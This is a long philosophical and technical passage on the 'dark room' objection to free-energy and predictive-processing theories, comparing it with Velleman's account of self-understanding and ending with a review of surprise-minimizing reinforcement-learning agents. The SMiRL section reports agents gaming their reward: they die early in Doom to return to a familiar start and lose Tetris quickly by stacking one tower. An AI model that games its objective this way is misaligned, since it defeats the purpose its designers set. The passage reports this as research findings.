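Friston answers the objection with a similar distinction. The entropy of an agent's sensations is low in a dark room, but the theory concerns their average surprisal under the agent's own model. For the agent that prefers to be fed, this average is 3.00 nats in the room and 0.68 in the orchard. Schwartenbeck and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) and consider the dark-room problem a misunderstanding of "surprise".

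Friston also accepts that some creatures, such as animals that have evolved to live in caves, should stay in the dark. He writes that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise says that a human doesn't expect to spend long in a dark room, "although a bat might".

The calculation shows that minimizing surprise doesn't by itself require an agent to stay in a dark room. But it assumes that the agent prefers to be fed. As with the man who keeps finding his coffee cold, the theory still has to explain why an agent that has spent a month in the dark doesn't come to prefer it.

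### Innate expectations of food and warmth

An obvious reason to leave the room is hunger. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, so an animal whose model predicts enough glucose and water will have growing prediction errors as it starves, however dark and quiet the room is.

Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut and predicting how his hunger will progress: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If hunger mattered only when it was unexpected, he would have no reason to get up. To explain why he gets up in terms of minimizing surprise, we have to assume that he keeps expecting to be fed even while he correctly predicts that he won't be.

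Some researchers therefore suggest that certain predictions are "stubborn" and resist contrary evidence. For example, people might have a fixed prediction that they drink when they are thirsty. Klein objects that people seem to revise this prediction easily. They stop drinking if they learn that the water is unsafe, observe a religious fast, or go on hunger strike. Supporters could build these exceptions into the prediction, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. With enough exceptions, the prediction would also describe what people do without explaining it.

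Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that such predictions can be outweighed without being revised. In their view, a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have more precision, and so more weight, than her expectations about food. This fits the fact that hunger strikers still feel hungry. It doesn't yet explain why a cause outweighs hunger for some prisoners but not others, but Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that expectations can gain precision through habit, or when people adopt goals from their parents and peers.

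We also need to explain how the body's needs get into the model. Sims points out that if the brain merely represented them, it should revise that representation when it turned out to be wrong. If they are instead fixed features of the body, such as its metabolism, we need to know how they affect what the brain infers. Sims thinks the free energy principle can help, because it treats the whole body as a model and natural selection as revising that model over many generations.

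Sims describes a bacterium that photosynthesises by day and fixes nitrogen by night, because the two processes are chemically incompatible. Its internal clock works like an expectation about when night will fall. If the bacterium is still photosynthesising when the clock is set to night, its high phosphate levels alter the protein that controls the clock, which resets the clock. The roughly 24-hour rhythm continues even in constant conditions, although the bacterium has no brain to store it. So an organism can inherit an expectation built into its chemistry, with some parts that respond to error and others that don't. An expectation of food might be similar, but someone would still have to find the mechanism that stops evidence of starvation from changing it.

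Suppose such a mechanism exists. *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) then adds a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that its occupant always has the right temperature, blood sugar and so on. This "Homeostatic Room" would fulfil every innate expectation about the state of the body, yet most people would still want to leave. Supporters of predictive processing can reply that people also expect to see their friends and go for walks, but those expectations are less plausibly innate.

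Preferences also can't simply reflect what has been normal for someone. Sims quotes Gershman and Daw (2012), who ask whether a person who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because being rich would be so unusual for her. Sims answers that she accepts it because she also has a deeper expectation of having enough to eat. This gives the right result, but the "deeper" expectation matters more to her even though it has come true less often, which makes it look a lot like a desire.

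### The value of information

An agent might also leave the room to learn something. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimizes expected free energy over a long period will look for observations it expects to change its beliefs. Exploring may increase the agent's prediction errors for a while, but will improve its predictions later.

We can also calculate expected free energy as the average surprisal under the preference prior minus the information the agent expects to gain. For the agent that prefers to be fed, the orchard has an average surprisal of 0.68. The agent doesn't know whether it will find fruit there, so it expects to gain 0.50 nats of information by going. Subtracting this gives 0.18, as before. So the unpredictability that seemed to be a reason to avoid the orchard is now a reason to go there. The room offers no information,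 so its score remains 3.00.

Even an agent with no preferences, whose prior gives one third to each outcome, will leave the dark room. The room scores 1.10 and the orchard 0.60, where lower is better, so the agent leaves out of curiosity alone. An orchard that fed it only half the time would score even better, at 0.41. But if the agent learned where the fruit was and could be certain of being fed, the orchard would score 1.10, the same as the room. Once there is nothing left to learn, only a preference for something outside will stop the agent from going back.

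Sun and Firestone object that people do many things that teach them very little. They replay favourite songs and reread poems they know well. A terminally ill person may take an exciting trip he has always wanted to take, although he has little time left to benefit from better predictions. Sun and Firestone also complain that Seth and colleagues don't specify how far ahead agents plan. If the period could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, supporters can choose whichever fits the behaviour.

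Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain in detail why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters, but they describe such behaviour as rare. Sun and Firestone think this is a mistake, since art, adventure and helping others are a large part of what makes people's lives meaningful.

An agent can vary what it does without being curious. Suppose its preference prior assigns a probability of 0.5 each to eating apples and eating pears. If it always ate apples, its observations would diverge from its preferences by 0.69 nats, whereas if it ate each half the time, the divergence would be zero. Schwartenbeck and colleagues argue along these lines that agents will try several options when none is clearly better than the others. This could explain why people alternate between favourite songs they know by heart, but only because their preferences already include those songs.

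### Expecting a changing world

In his own reply, Friston emphasises that animals evolved in a changing world. An animal whose ancestors survived by moving between food, water and shelter will have a model that predicts a varied series of sensations, including those of its own movements, so it would find constant darkness surprising. This reply also applies to the Homeostatic Room, because even perfect comfort would become surprising if it never varied.

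Someone can expect the world to change without expecting the room she is in to change. Someone who has lived in a cellar for years can be confident that the weather outside will be different tomorrow and that the cellar will be just as dark. To leave, she has to expect that she herself will move around. Whether she expects this depends on what kind of creature she is, and therefore on her niche.

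In the 2012 conversation, Andy Clark says he can't see what in the theory fixes the niche or the period over which to average surprise. Friston replies that for any environment there is exactly one model with the lowest free energy, and that natural selection favours it. Clark points out that many animals survive in the same wood in different ways, and he isn't sure what it would mean to call one optimal. Friston says we could in principle rank them by their average surprise. But a beetle that spends its life under a log might well rank above a swallow that migrates across continents, and the ranking wouldn't explain why swallows exist.

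Thornton's example is a set of robots for filming football matches. All of them minimize surprise, but they assign probabilities in different ways, and none of them films the match. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the image, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edges more sharply. Another expects blobs and does nothing. A third expects texture, so it wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag in a back room. The last one recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and runs away.

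Clark replies that if robots had to behave in certain ways to survive and reproduce, selection would favour those with suitable probabilities. This is true, but then the job of filming football determines which probabilities are suitable. We couldn't work out what that job was just from knowing that all the robots minimize surprise.

### Whether the theory can explain anything at all

If agents leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, then supporters of predictive processing can explain any behaviour by a suitable prediction. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all human behaviour by reinforcement, or reward. Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that people do many things that nobody rewards, such as talking to themselves or imitating the sound of a car. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves, because doing these things feels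 rewarding. Chomsky replied that this is either false or so flexible that it fits any behaviour. Sun and Firestone see the same problem in predictive processing. People may not have predictions about how long they stay in rooms. But if supporters can assume such predictions whenever they need them, they can also say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still.

Friston had already accepted part of this charge in 2012. He said the theory contains a deliberate tautology, like the statement that surviving organisms are well adapted because they have survived. But he thought the theory also had content, because organisms have to work with free energy rather than surprise itself, and he thought this explained why they perceive the world at all.

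Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the theory makes testable predictions once we specify an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, because everything else the organism does must then follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. They add that ordinary explanations are often circular too, such as when we say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. Seth and colleagues say that the free energy principle is a framework rather than a hypothesis, so it can't itself be tested. They think it is valuable because it leads to testable models, such as models of how people move their eyes to explore a scene.

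How good these answers are depends on how researchers find out what an agent expects. If we gave the agent in the orchard a preference prior of 0.90 for being fed only because we had seen it leave the room, we would have explained nothing. But if we estimated the prior from its earlier choices between foods and then predicted that it would leave, our prediction could be wrong. Specific models can be tested this way, but the claim that *everything* people do minimizes prediction error is much harder to test, because nobody has an independent list of what people expect.

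Sun and Firestone make a similar point in their rejoinder. They grant that a framework may not be falsifiable, but ask which mental phenomena it helps to explain. Reinforcement wasn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the claim that it explains everything people do could be false, and it turned out to be. They also note that both replies call the theory testable without saying what evidence should reduce our confidence in it.

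Sims doesn't think unfalsifiability is a serious problem in itself, because natural selection also looks true by definition when stated generally, yet almost everyone regards it as an empirical theory. Sims takes another of Klein's arguments more seriously. Klein says that a tautology can at best give us reason to believe something is the case, whereas a good explanation identifies its cause. He compares the free energy principle to a frictionless plane in physics, which is useful for developing hypotheses although no such plane exists.

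The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also repeated the dark-room objection, concluding that there is "more to life" than reducing surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on the theory, responds that models differ between species and individuals, so we have to work out what each agent is minimizing. This defends the principle, but the details of each case would then provide most of the explanation.

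### Whether predictions can replace desires

In *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) regards the dark room as one example of a general difficulty with motivation. He says the theory's toolkit contains "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". For example, if a thirsty woman drinks because she predicts that she is drinking, it isn't clear why she doesn't just revise the prediction, which might be easier than finding water.

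Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that there is no essential difference between beliefs and desires. A prediction drives action if it has enough precision and is revised to fit the evidence if it has too little, and its precision can change over time. For example, a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths has a goal to live up to. If she keeps getting poor results, she may lower her opinion of herself, and the goal becomes an ordinary belief. On their view, people learn when to act on a prediction and when to give it up. They call the predictions that drive action optimistic, and suggest that people with depression are less motivated partly because they are more realistic.

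According to Sun and Firestone, this optimism reintroduces desires. Being optimistic roughly means expecting to get what you want. An ascetic might optimistically expect a day of solitary meditation, while someone else expects a feast with friends, and their expectations seem to differ because they want different things.

They also ask why pessimistic predictions aren't self-fulfilling. Suppose a woman is going out for the evening and predicts, from experience, that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. But if people act to make their predictions come true, her prediction should lead her to drink more, and her friends, who now share it, should encourage her. Similarly, people who expect the stock market to crash don't usually try to make it crash.

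Active inference can explain the woman's evening if it separates forecasts from preferences. She might forecast a 0.8 chance of drinking too much while her preference prior gives it only 0.1. Leaving some of her cash at home brings what she expects to observe closer to what she prefers. The charge about optimism is also less damaging to this version, because evolution and upbringing could give her a preference prior without her first desiring the same thing.

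But a preference prior then does nearly everything that a desire does. It persists when the evidence is against it, moves the agent to act, and differs between an ascetic and someone who likes feasts. So the theory expresses desires as probabilities rather than replacing them. This is still useful, because it puts food and information on the same scale and lets us calculate when an agent should explore. But the agent still goes to the orchard because it prefers being fed to being in the dark, even if the theory calls that preference a prediction.

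Another option is to add mechanisms that seek rewards without using a model of the world. Sims notes that this would solve the dark-room problem immediately, since such mechanisms don't minimize surprise. But supporters would have to give up the claim that the theory is universal. In the more detailed proposals, a predictive model controls when these mechanisms are used, so the original problem returns.

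Klein also doubts that a brain could rely on prediction errors alone, even if the mathematics worked. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant in the living room. If the error signal that reaches the higher levels of your brain indicates only that the prediction was wrong, your brain has to try one prediction after another. That takes time, which is a serious disadvantage when a lion is approaching. If the signal specifies exactly how the scene differs from the prediction, it has to carry as much information as a description of the elephant, so the brain might as well send the description. Klein accepts that predictive models work well for some tasks, including the control of movement and parts of early vision, but he doesn't think we can assume that motivation works the same way.

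Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the paradox with a simulated agent and propose that it arises mainly from a different assumption, the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. A thermostat works without an accurate model. If it is set to 20 degrees in a house that is at 15, the setting is false as a description of the house, and the mismatch turns the heating on. Lowering the setting to 15 would make it accurate but leave the house cold. Similarly, a preference prior of 0.90 for being fed is a very inaccurate forecast for an agent sitting in the dark, and this mismatch makes the agent get up.

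This diagnosis makes the dark room much less puzzling, but it challenges Hohwy's idea that agents act to gain evidence for their models. If part of the model consists of targets, reaching them isn't obviously a way of gaining evidence. A thermostat that warms the house to 20 degrees reaches its setting without confirming a hypothesis about the house.

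## Whether an agent could understand itself best by doing nothing

An agent that aims to understand itself may seem to have as much reason to be inactive as one that aims to avoid surprise. Someone who does and wants little has little to explain and rarely has conflicting motives. According to the inertia objection, if self-understanding were the constitutive aim of action, agents should do nothing, or only what is simple and habitual. Velleman seems to invite this objection in his 2004 replies to critics, where he writes that an agent makes sure he knows what he is doing "by not doing anything until he knows that he is going to do it". An agent who never did anything would meet this condition.

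Suppose a law student wants to become a judge but is lazy. She plans to spend Saturday revising, watches television until the evening, and then asks herself what she has been doing. She could avoid this kind of puzzle by sitting still. She could also follow a fixed timetable, with the same lunch and the same walk every day, so that she could explain everything she did by habit. Or she could stop wanting to be a judge. Watching television all Saturday would then make sense, because her laziness would no longer conflict with her ambition. This last possibility is the most serious for Velleman, because the obvious reason for her not to sit still is that she has motives for doing something else, and here she gets rid of them.

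The philosopher Clea Rees comes close to this version of the objection in a note to her critique of *How We Get Along*. Velleman argues that someone whose laziness frustrates her ambitions would make more sense to herself if she overcame it. Rees points out that he assumes either that the person can't abandon her ambitions instead, or that she would make less sense if she did. Rees doubts that overcoming a vice always makes more sense than the alternatives, but she doesn't develop the point. Her main argument, about vice more generally, is that some people would make no more sense to themselves or to others if they reformed, and that a person can even become more intelligible by getting worse. For example, if the student's friends have always known her as lazy, they may find her easier to understand once she stops talking about becoming a judge.

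### Doing things only if they make sense

The force of the objection depends on what the aim is. In Katsafanas's reconstruction of the theory, agents have reason to act in ways that promote knowledge of what they are doing. If so, the student apparently has a reason to choose the way of life that would give her the most of this knowledge, which may well be a very simple one.

Velleman describes the aim differently in his 2014 reply to Phil Clark. A rational believer aims to believe things only if they are true, and he also needs a reason to have an opinion on the subject. If he tried to collect as many true beliefs as possible, he might spend his life memorising telephone directories. Similarly, a rational agent aims to do things only if they make sense, and she also needs a motive for doing them. She doesn't try to do as many intelligible things as possible.

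Velleman contrasts this with searching. A man who hasn't begun to look for his keys may have no aim that concerns finding them, so he achieves nothing by not looking. But as soon as the student considers doing something, she aims to do it only if it will make sense. She can satisfy this aim by doing it and understanding what she does, or by not doing it if she wouldn't understand it.

This answers someone who thinks that agents should fill their days with easily understood actions, such as counting ceiling tiles. But it makes doing nothing look better, because if the aim were only to avoid unintelligible actions, a person who did nothing would satisfy it completely.

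Velleman therefore has to say that sitting still can be hard to understand. He thinks a reason against doing something is a consideration that makes it harder to understand why one would do it. In his example, "buying shoes I don't need" describes a purchase accurately but gives no clue why anyone would make it. Similarly, a hungry man in front of a sandwich he is free to eat can describe himself as "sitting here hungry and not eating", but that doesn't help him understand why he isn't eating. And if a grieving woman held back her tears without knowing why, this would make less sense to her than crying.

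Inactivity makes sense when something explains it. The man may be fasting, and the woman may not want to upset her children. Velleman gives the example of someone who turns down wine because he doesn't drink. His theory therefore implies that whether people should do nothing depends on what else is true of them. Doing nothing is a poor choice for someone who is hungry and has no reason to fast.

This reply assumes that a person who sits still is continuing to decide what to do. Velleman allows that people can also stop being agents, for instance by dozing off. A man who is asleep can't fail to understand his actions because he isn't performing any, so the aim of self-understanding might seem to favor sleeping as much as he can. Velleman answers that reasons for acting apply to a person only while he functions as an agent, and aren't reasons for him to start or go on being one. The aim therefore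 gives him no reason to prefer sleep to waking life. Deciding to go to bed is an action, though, and it makes sense if he is tired.

### Keeping to a routine

Velleman has less to say against a life of routine, because habits help to explain what people do. He mentions a man who explains arriving early by saying that he is punctual. The man is citing a trait that makes his arrival intelligible, rather than anything he will gain by being early. The more regular his life is, the more often he can give explanations like this.

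But people don't need routine to know what they are going to do. If the woman in the restaurant wants something light, she can explain having the salad at least as well as having her usual Friday soup. Routine has an advantage only when her other motives are nearly balanced, because then "I always have the soup" is the best explanation available. Velleman's theory does seem to favour the familiar in such cases, which is a mild form of conservatism that many people share.

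Katsafanas's own theory avoids inertia. Drawing on Nietzsche, he argues that every action aims at encountering and overcoming resistance, as well as at its particular end. When he writes a chapter, he also aims to create difficulties for himself to overcome. Human drives, in his view, seek activity rather than some final result, so no achievement puts an end to them. An agent with this aim would fail by sitting still, because that involves no resistance to overcome. But this aim is harder to find in ordinary behaviour than the aim of self-understanding. People who take a nap after lunch don't seem to be looking for obstacles, but they usually know what they are doing and why. Katsafanas admits that his view is counterintuitive at first, but thinks the evidence about human motivation supports it.

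### How the replies compare with those about the dark room

Both Velleman and the supporters of predictive processing reply that inactivity is wrong for this particular creature. The hungry man should eat because he is hungry. The agent in the earlier example leaves the dark room for the orchard because its preference prior favours being fed. If the man were fasting, or if the agent's prior favoured darkness, they should stay where they are. In both theories, a creature's particular ends come from something other than the aim that all such creatures are supposed to share.

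Phil Clark raises this possibility for Velleman in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*. He points out that even if every agent wants to understand itself, what makes for self-understanding might always depend on desires that the agent happens to have. There would then be no particular thing that every agent had reason to do. Whether it made sense to get out of the chair, for example, would depend on who was sitting there.

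Curiosity is a partial exception. It gets even an agent with no preferences out of the dark room, and if the law student lost every other motive, it might still get her out of her chair to see what was going on around her. But in both cases curiosity ends once there is nothing left to learn. It also isn't part of what Velleman means by action. He thinks human beings have a drive for self-understanding because they are curious, but a creature might have that drive without being curious about anything else.

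The comparison fails because the two theories describe hunger differently. Velleman can treat it as a motive in its own right. He thinks a reason must cite something that already moves the agent, since otherwise the reason would have nothing to make sense of. His theory is therefore consistent with the hungry man's end coming from his hunger.

If predictive processing is to explain everything the brain does, it has to describe hunger as a kind of prediction. In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims argues that if the states that drive action only predict the future, we may no longer be able to distinguish what is probable for an agent from what is valuable to it. We need this distinction to explain why people want things they are unlikely to get, as when an exile longs to go home although she is nearly certain she never will.

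Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* that this worry is misplaced, because desires emerge within the predictive scheme as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape an agent's predictions. The exile's longing might consist of many connected expectations about her family, her language and the kind of life she leads. This plausibly describes how a longing affects someone's thoughts, but it doesn't solve the problem of stubborn predictions, since her longing has to persist despite the evidence that she won't go home.

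Inertia is a greater threat to predictive processing than to Velleman because predictive processing treats motives such as hunger and ambition as predictions. If they are predictions, an agent could remove them by revising them, just as it revises its prediction that its coffee is hot when it finds the coffee cold. For Velleman, understanding that one is hungry does not make the hunger go away. He would have to show that the drive for self-understanding sometimes changes a person's other motives, and he thinks it does.

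### Giving up motives in order to make sense

Velleman says that people acquire traits and attitudes by acting them out. A vague reaction can turn into a definite attitude when someone names it and behaves accordingly. For example, a man who feels uneasy at a party may decide that he is shy, spend the evening by the wall, and end up a little shyer. Velleman insists that an agent has to *be* the character he plays, because if he merely pretends, he is deceiving himself.

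People can do the same with principles. In his 2004 replies, Velleman suggests that when someone takes a stand for some things and against others, he gains a general description of part of his conduct and an extra incentive to live up to it, because doing so makes him easier to understand. The law student could become more ambitious this way, or she could decide that she is against careerism and grow into a person who doesn't care about being a judge.

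She may not succeed. As in Velleman's account of weakness of will, people sometimes count on a thought about themselves coming true when it won't. If she tells herself that she has lost interest in the law, but lies awake envying her friends' jobs, she will understand herself less well than when she admitted to being ambitious and lazy. Motives like hunger and grief are even harder to get rid of this way. So an agent can become more intelligible by giving up a motive only if she really stops having it.

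Some motives do disappear, and Velleman's standard of consistency does little to prevent this. He argues elsewhere that the axioms of decision theory are norms of rationality because they help people know themselves. One axiom is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice. Preferences that satisfy the axioms fit together into a single description of what the person wants. But a person who is indifferent between all possible outcomes also satisfies the axioms, so someone whose preferences conflict could remove the conflicts by giving up all her preferences.

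A better reply is that giving up an ambition is itself an action, so it has to make sense in light of her current motives. While she still longs to be a judge, "I'm giving up the law so that I'll be easier to understand" is a strange explanation of her behaviour. The drive for self-understanding can't supply the missing motive, because it only reinforces or opposes motives she already has. This seems to rule out someone who cares about many things renouncing them all for clarity.

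It doesn't rule out a gradual version of the same change. Suppose the student is tired, so she leaves the debating society. She then sees less of her friends, and after a while it makes sense to turn down their invitations. She had talked about the law mainly with them, and a year later the law matters so little to her that she drops out. Each step made sense given what she wanted at the time, and the drive for self-understanding may have reinforced each one slightly. She would have been horrified if someone had described the result at the start, but she never did anything she couldn't understand.

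The same process could have made her life fuller. If she had joined a choir because a friend asked her to, she might have come to think of herself as a singer, and then wanted to sing more. So Velleman's theory implies that people tend to become what they take themselves to be, not that they drift towards doing nothing. But the aim of self-understanding doesn't require them to become people who want a great deal. The people around her may keep her from changing, because she needs to make sense to them as well, but if Rees is right, they may equally well keep her lazy.

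### An agent that learns to prefer the dark

We can work out how a gradual change of this kind would affect the agent that chooses between the dark room and the orchard. Its preference prior gave 0.90 to being fed and 0.05 each to being hungry and being in the dark. Suppose these numbers summarise 20 remembered days, 18 fed, one hungry and one in the dark. Someone now locks the agent in the dark room, and it adds each day there to its record like any other evidence. When the door opens, it compares the two places by their expected free energy, where lower is better. It still expects to be fed on 80 per cent of days in the orchard.

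| Days locked in | Prior for dark | Score of room | Score of orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 1.10 |

The agent would still leave after 15 days but would stay after 16, although nothing about the orchard has changed. It stays because its preferences have come to match its circumstances.

Modellers can prevent this by holding the preference prior fixed, and natural selection may have done something similar for hunger. They could also let the agent choose whether to change its preferences. If it judged the change by the preferences it had on the first day, it would foresee a life in the dark, give that life a score of 3.00, and refuse. If it judged the change by the preferences it would have afterwards, it could accept almost anything. By making its prior for darkness 1, it would bring the score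 of the room down to zero, but it could do the same for the orchard by making its preferences match what it expects to find there. Minimizing expected free energy doesn't tell it which set of preferences to use. (The same question arises for artificial agents that can modify themselves.)

### Withdrawal in depression

People with depression often lose interest in things they used to enjoy, see less of their friends and stay at home. This looks like a human version of the dark room. The philosopher Regina Fabry alludes to the objection in the title of her predictive-processing account of major depression, *Into the dark room* (2020).

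The example of the room and the orchard allows two descriptions of such a person. Her preferences may have changed, as they did for the agent that spent a month locked in. Or her preferences may be the same while her forecasts have become worse. If the original agent came to believe that it would never find any fruit, the orchard would score 3.00, the same as the room. The agent would then have no reason to go out, but it would still be as far from what it prefers as before. For the agent that has learned to prefer the dark, the room scores only 0.48.

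Worse forecasts seem to fit depression better than adapted preferences do. If these scores are at all related to how people feel, someone whose preferences had adapted to staying at home should be fairly content there. People with depression are usually miserable, and many badly want to enjoy being with their friends again, so they are poor examples of agents who have made themselves easier to satisfy.

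They are also poor examples of people who understand themselves well. A woman who has stayed in bed until noon every day for a month can predict that she will do it tomorrow. But if she still cares about her work and her friends, she may have no idea why she can't get up. On Velleman's theory, her behaviour is predictable but doesn't make sense to her. It might make more sense if she began to think of herself as someone who doesn't go out. The drive for self-understanding would then reinforce her withdrawal, and she could grow into this view of herself as the man at the party grew into his shyness.

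Withdrawal alone is weak evidence for either account. The woman may stay at home because she is exhausted, or because she doesn't expect to enjoy herself, and neither explanation requires her to find a predictable life attractive. Researchers could test whether predictability attracts people by offering them two activities they expect to be equally pleasant and equally tiring, one more predictable than the other. If people with depression chose the predictable one more often than other people, this would support the idea that they withdraw partly to avoid surprise. To support Velleman's account, researchers would have to show that people withdraw more when they come to see themselves as withdrawn, even if their mood and energy stay the same.

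A contented hermit is closer to what the inertia objection describes. Suppose he has gradually lost interest in company, money and reputation, and now spends his days in a hut with a small garden. He knows what he is doing and why, and what he observes each day is close to what he prefers. Neither Velleman's theory nor predictive processing gives him a reason to want more. This counts against them only if something has gone wrong with his life, and people who admire hermits don't think it has.

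## What artificial agents trained to minimize surprise have done

The agent that learned to prefer the dark was only a calculation, but researchers have trained working programs on much the same principle. In *SMiRL* (short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers usually choose rewards to suit a task, such as points for winning a game. A SMiRL agent instead gets reward for observing things like those it has already observed.

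### How SMiRL works

After each action, the agent observes a new state. The algorithm looks up the probability that its current model gives to this state and pays the logarithm as a reward:

$$r_t = \ln p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

Here *s* is the new state and *θ* is the parameters of a model fitted to the states seen so far. The reward is therefore the negative surprisal. The algorithm then adds the new state to its record and refits the model. In the basic version, the record is cleared at the start of each episode, such as one game, while the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) keeps improving across episodes.

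The models can be very simple. In Tetris, the model is just the proportion of past steps at which each square of the board held a block.

Berseth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that builds a shelter to protect itself from changeable weather. Suppose the robot observes only whether it is wet or dry. We start its record of observations with one imaginary wet step and one imaginary dry step, so that its model never gives a probability of zero to something it hasn't seen yet.

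| Step | Outdoors | Probability | Reward | In the shelter | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | 1/2 | −0.69 | dry | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| 2 | wet | 1/3 | −1.10 | dry | 2/3 | −0.41 |
| 3 | dry | 1/2 | −0.69 | dry | 3/4 | −0.29 |
| Total | | | −2.48 | | | −1.39 |

The reward for a state depends on the states that came before it. A dry step has a reward of −0.22 after three dry steps but −1.61 after three wet ones. SMiRL therefore gives the policy the current state, the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, so that the policy can plan for what will become familiar.

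Suppose it has rained on the robot for three steps in a row, and it is wet outdoors half the time. On the next step, the robot would score −1.61 if it entered the shelter and an average of −0.92 if it stayed outdoors. But over the next twenty steps, it would score a total of −9.3 in the shelter and −15.7 outdoors if ten of the steps were wet. The robot should go in, although being dry will surprise it at first.

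Designers of active-inference agents usually specify the preference prior themselves, whereas a SMiRL agent builds something like one from its own experience. But designers can also add states to its record of experience before it starts. When Berseth and colleagues started this record with a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, the agent tried to arrange its blocks in that pattern.

### Tetris, Doom and falling robots

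The SMiRL agent played Tetris on a board four squares wide and ten high, with pieces made of three squares. Berseth and colleagues compared it with two novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND, which reward an agent for observations that it predicts badly. They also trained an "oracle" on the true objective, with a penalty for losing the game. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and didn't lose, matching the oracle. Clearing rows keeps the board in familiar states. The novelty-seeking agents made increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse.

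In two scenarios from the video game Doom, enemies threw fireballs at the agent and the researchers counted the damage. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge, while the novelty seekers again got worse as they trained. The researchers also measured how often a simulated humanoid fell. With SMiRL, it learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal as objects hit it, but the novelty seekers jumped off both.

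SMiRL did less well when the agent had to explore before it could find a predictable place. On a treadmill, the humanoid learned to jump forward but not to walk well, and it walked better when the researchers added a reward for novelty. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chased the agent, which could escape to a safe room through doors that moved between episodes. With SMiRL alone, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room. With a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early on but much less later.

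Agents also tried to end their episodes early. In Doom, they learned to die as soon as possible because this returned them to a familiar starting position, and the researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents could lose quickly by stacking all the pieces in one tower, so the researchers let the episode and its record continue after a loss. When rewards are logarithms of probabilities, as in Tetris, they are never positive, so a shorter episode also collects fewer penalties. The agents therefore learned to survive partly because the researchers had stopped them from avoiding surprise in an easier way, by ending the episode.

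### Why quiet surroundings produce idleness

The robot benefits from its shelter only because the weather outside changes. If the weather were always dry, every plan would score −1.39 over the first three steps, so the robot would have no incentive to build anything. If moving around also made its observations more varied, the robot would do best to stand still.

Berseth and colleagues tested for this by estimating the entropy of the states that different agents visited. Their figures are comparable only within a row, and can be negative where the observations are continuous:

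| Game | Novelty-seeking (RND) | Acting at random | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |
| Berzerk | 197.2 | 180.0 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 264.4 | 269.1 | 274.9 |

In Tetris, an agent that presses buttons at random gets almost as much variety as one that looks for it, and reducing that variety takes skill. In the Atari game Berzerk, the random agent's states are already nearly as predictable as the SMiRL agent's, so there is little to gain by learning. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to perform poorly on most Atari games for this reason. In River Raid, SMiRL did worse than random even at minimizing surprise. Assault was an exception, where the SMiRL agent hid on the left of the screen and became good at shooting ships.

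Rewarding an agent for minimizing surprise can also impair learning if the reward is weighted too heavily. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) added this reward to the ordinary reward of a program that sets energy prices for simulated office workers. With a weight of 0.12 on surprise, the program learned equally good prices in about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000. With a weight of 0.25 or more, it settled on worse prices than a program without the extra reward, perhaps because it explored too little.

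### The noisy screen

Novelty-seeking agents have the opposite weakness. In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), agents earned reward for high surprisal and explored several difficult environments efficiently. But static on a television is always unpredictable, so an agent that finds it keeps earning reward and may go on watching. Jürgen Schmidhuber described this weakness in 2010, and researchers call it the noisy-TV problem.

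Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, calculated how strongly unpredictable observations attract an idealised agent that makes its observations as varied as possible. The agent spends time in each state in proportion to $e^h$, where *h* is the entropy of what it observes there. Suppose there are three dark rooms and a fourth with a screen that shows one of 20 pictures at random. The dark rooms have an entropy of zero and the screen has ln 20, so the agent spends 20 times as long at the screen as in any one dark room, which is 20/23 of its time, or 87 per cent. With 1,000 pictures, this rises to 99.7 per cent.

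An agent rewarded for gaining information rather than for surprise should stop seeking out the pictures once it has learned that they are random, because another picture gives it no new information about the world. Expected free energy rewards information in this sense. However, the agent then has to distinguish what it hasn't yet learned from what is unpredictable, and Fickinger and colleagues point out that this is still difficult with large neural networks.

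### Combining the two motives

Fickinger and colleagues instead had two policies take turns controlling one body. The Control policy gets SMiRL's reward for familiar observations. The Explore policy gets more reward the more surprising Control's turn is. If Control can easily walk away from a noisy screen, Explore gains little by leading it there, so Explore has to find situations that are harder to recover from. They proved that the pair will come within one turn of every state if Control can always reach a dark room in exactly one turn.

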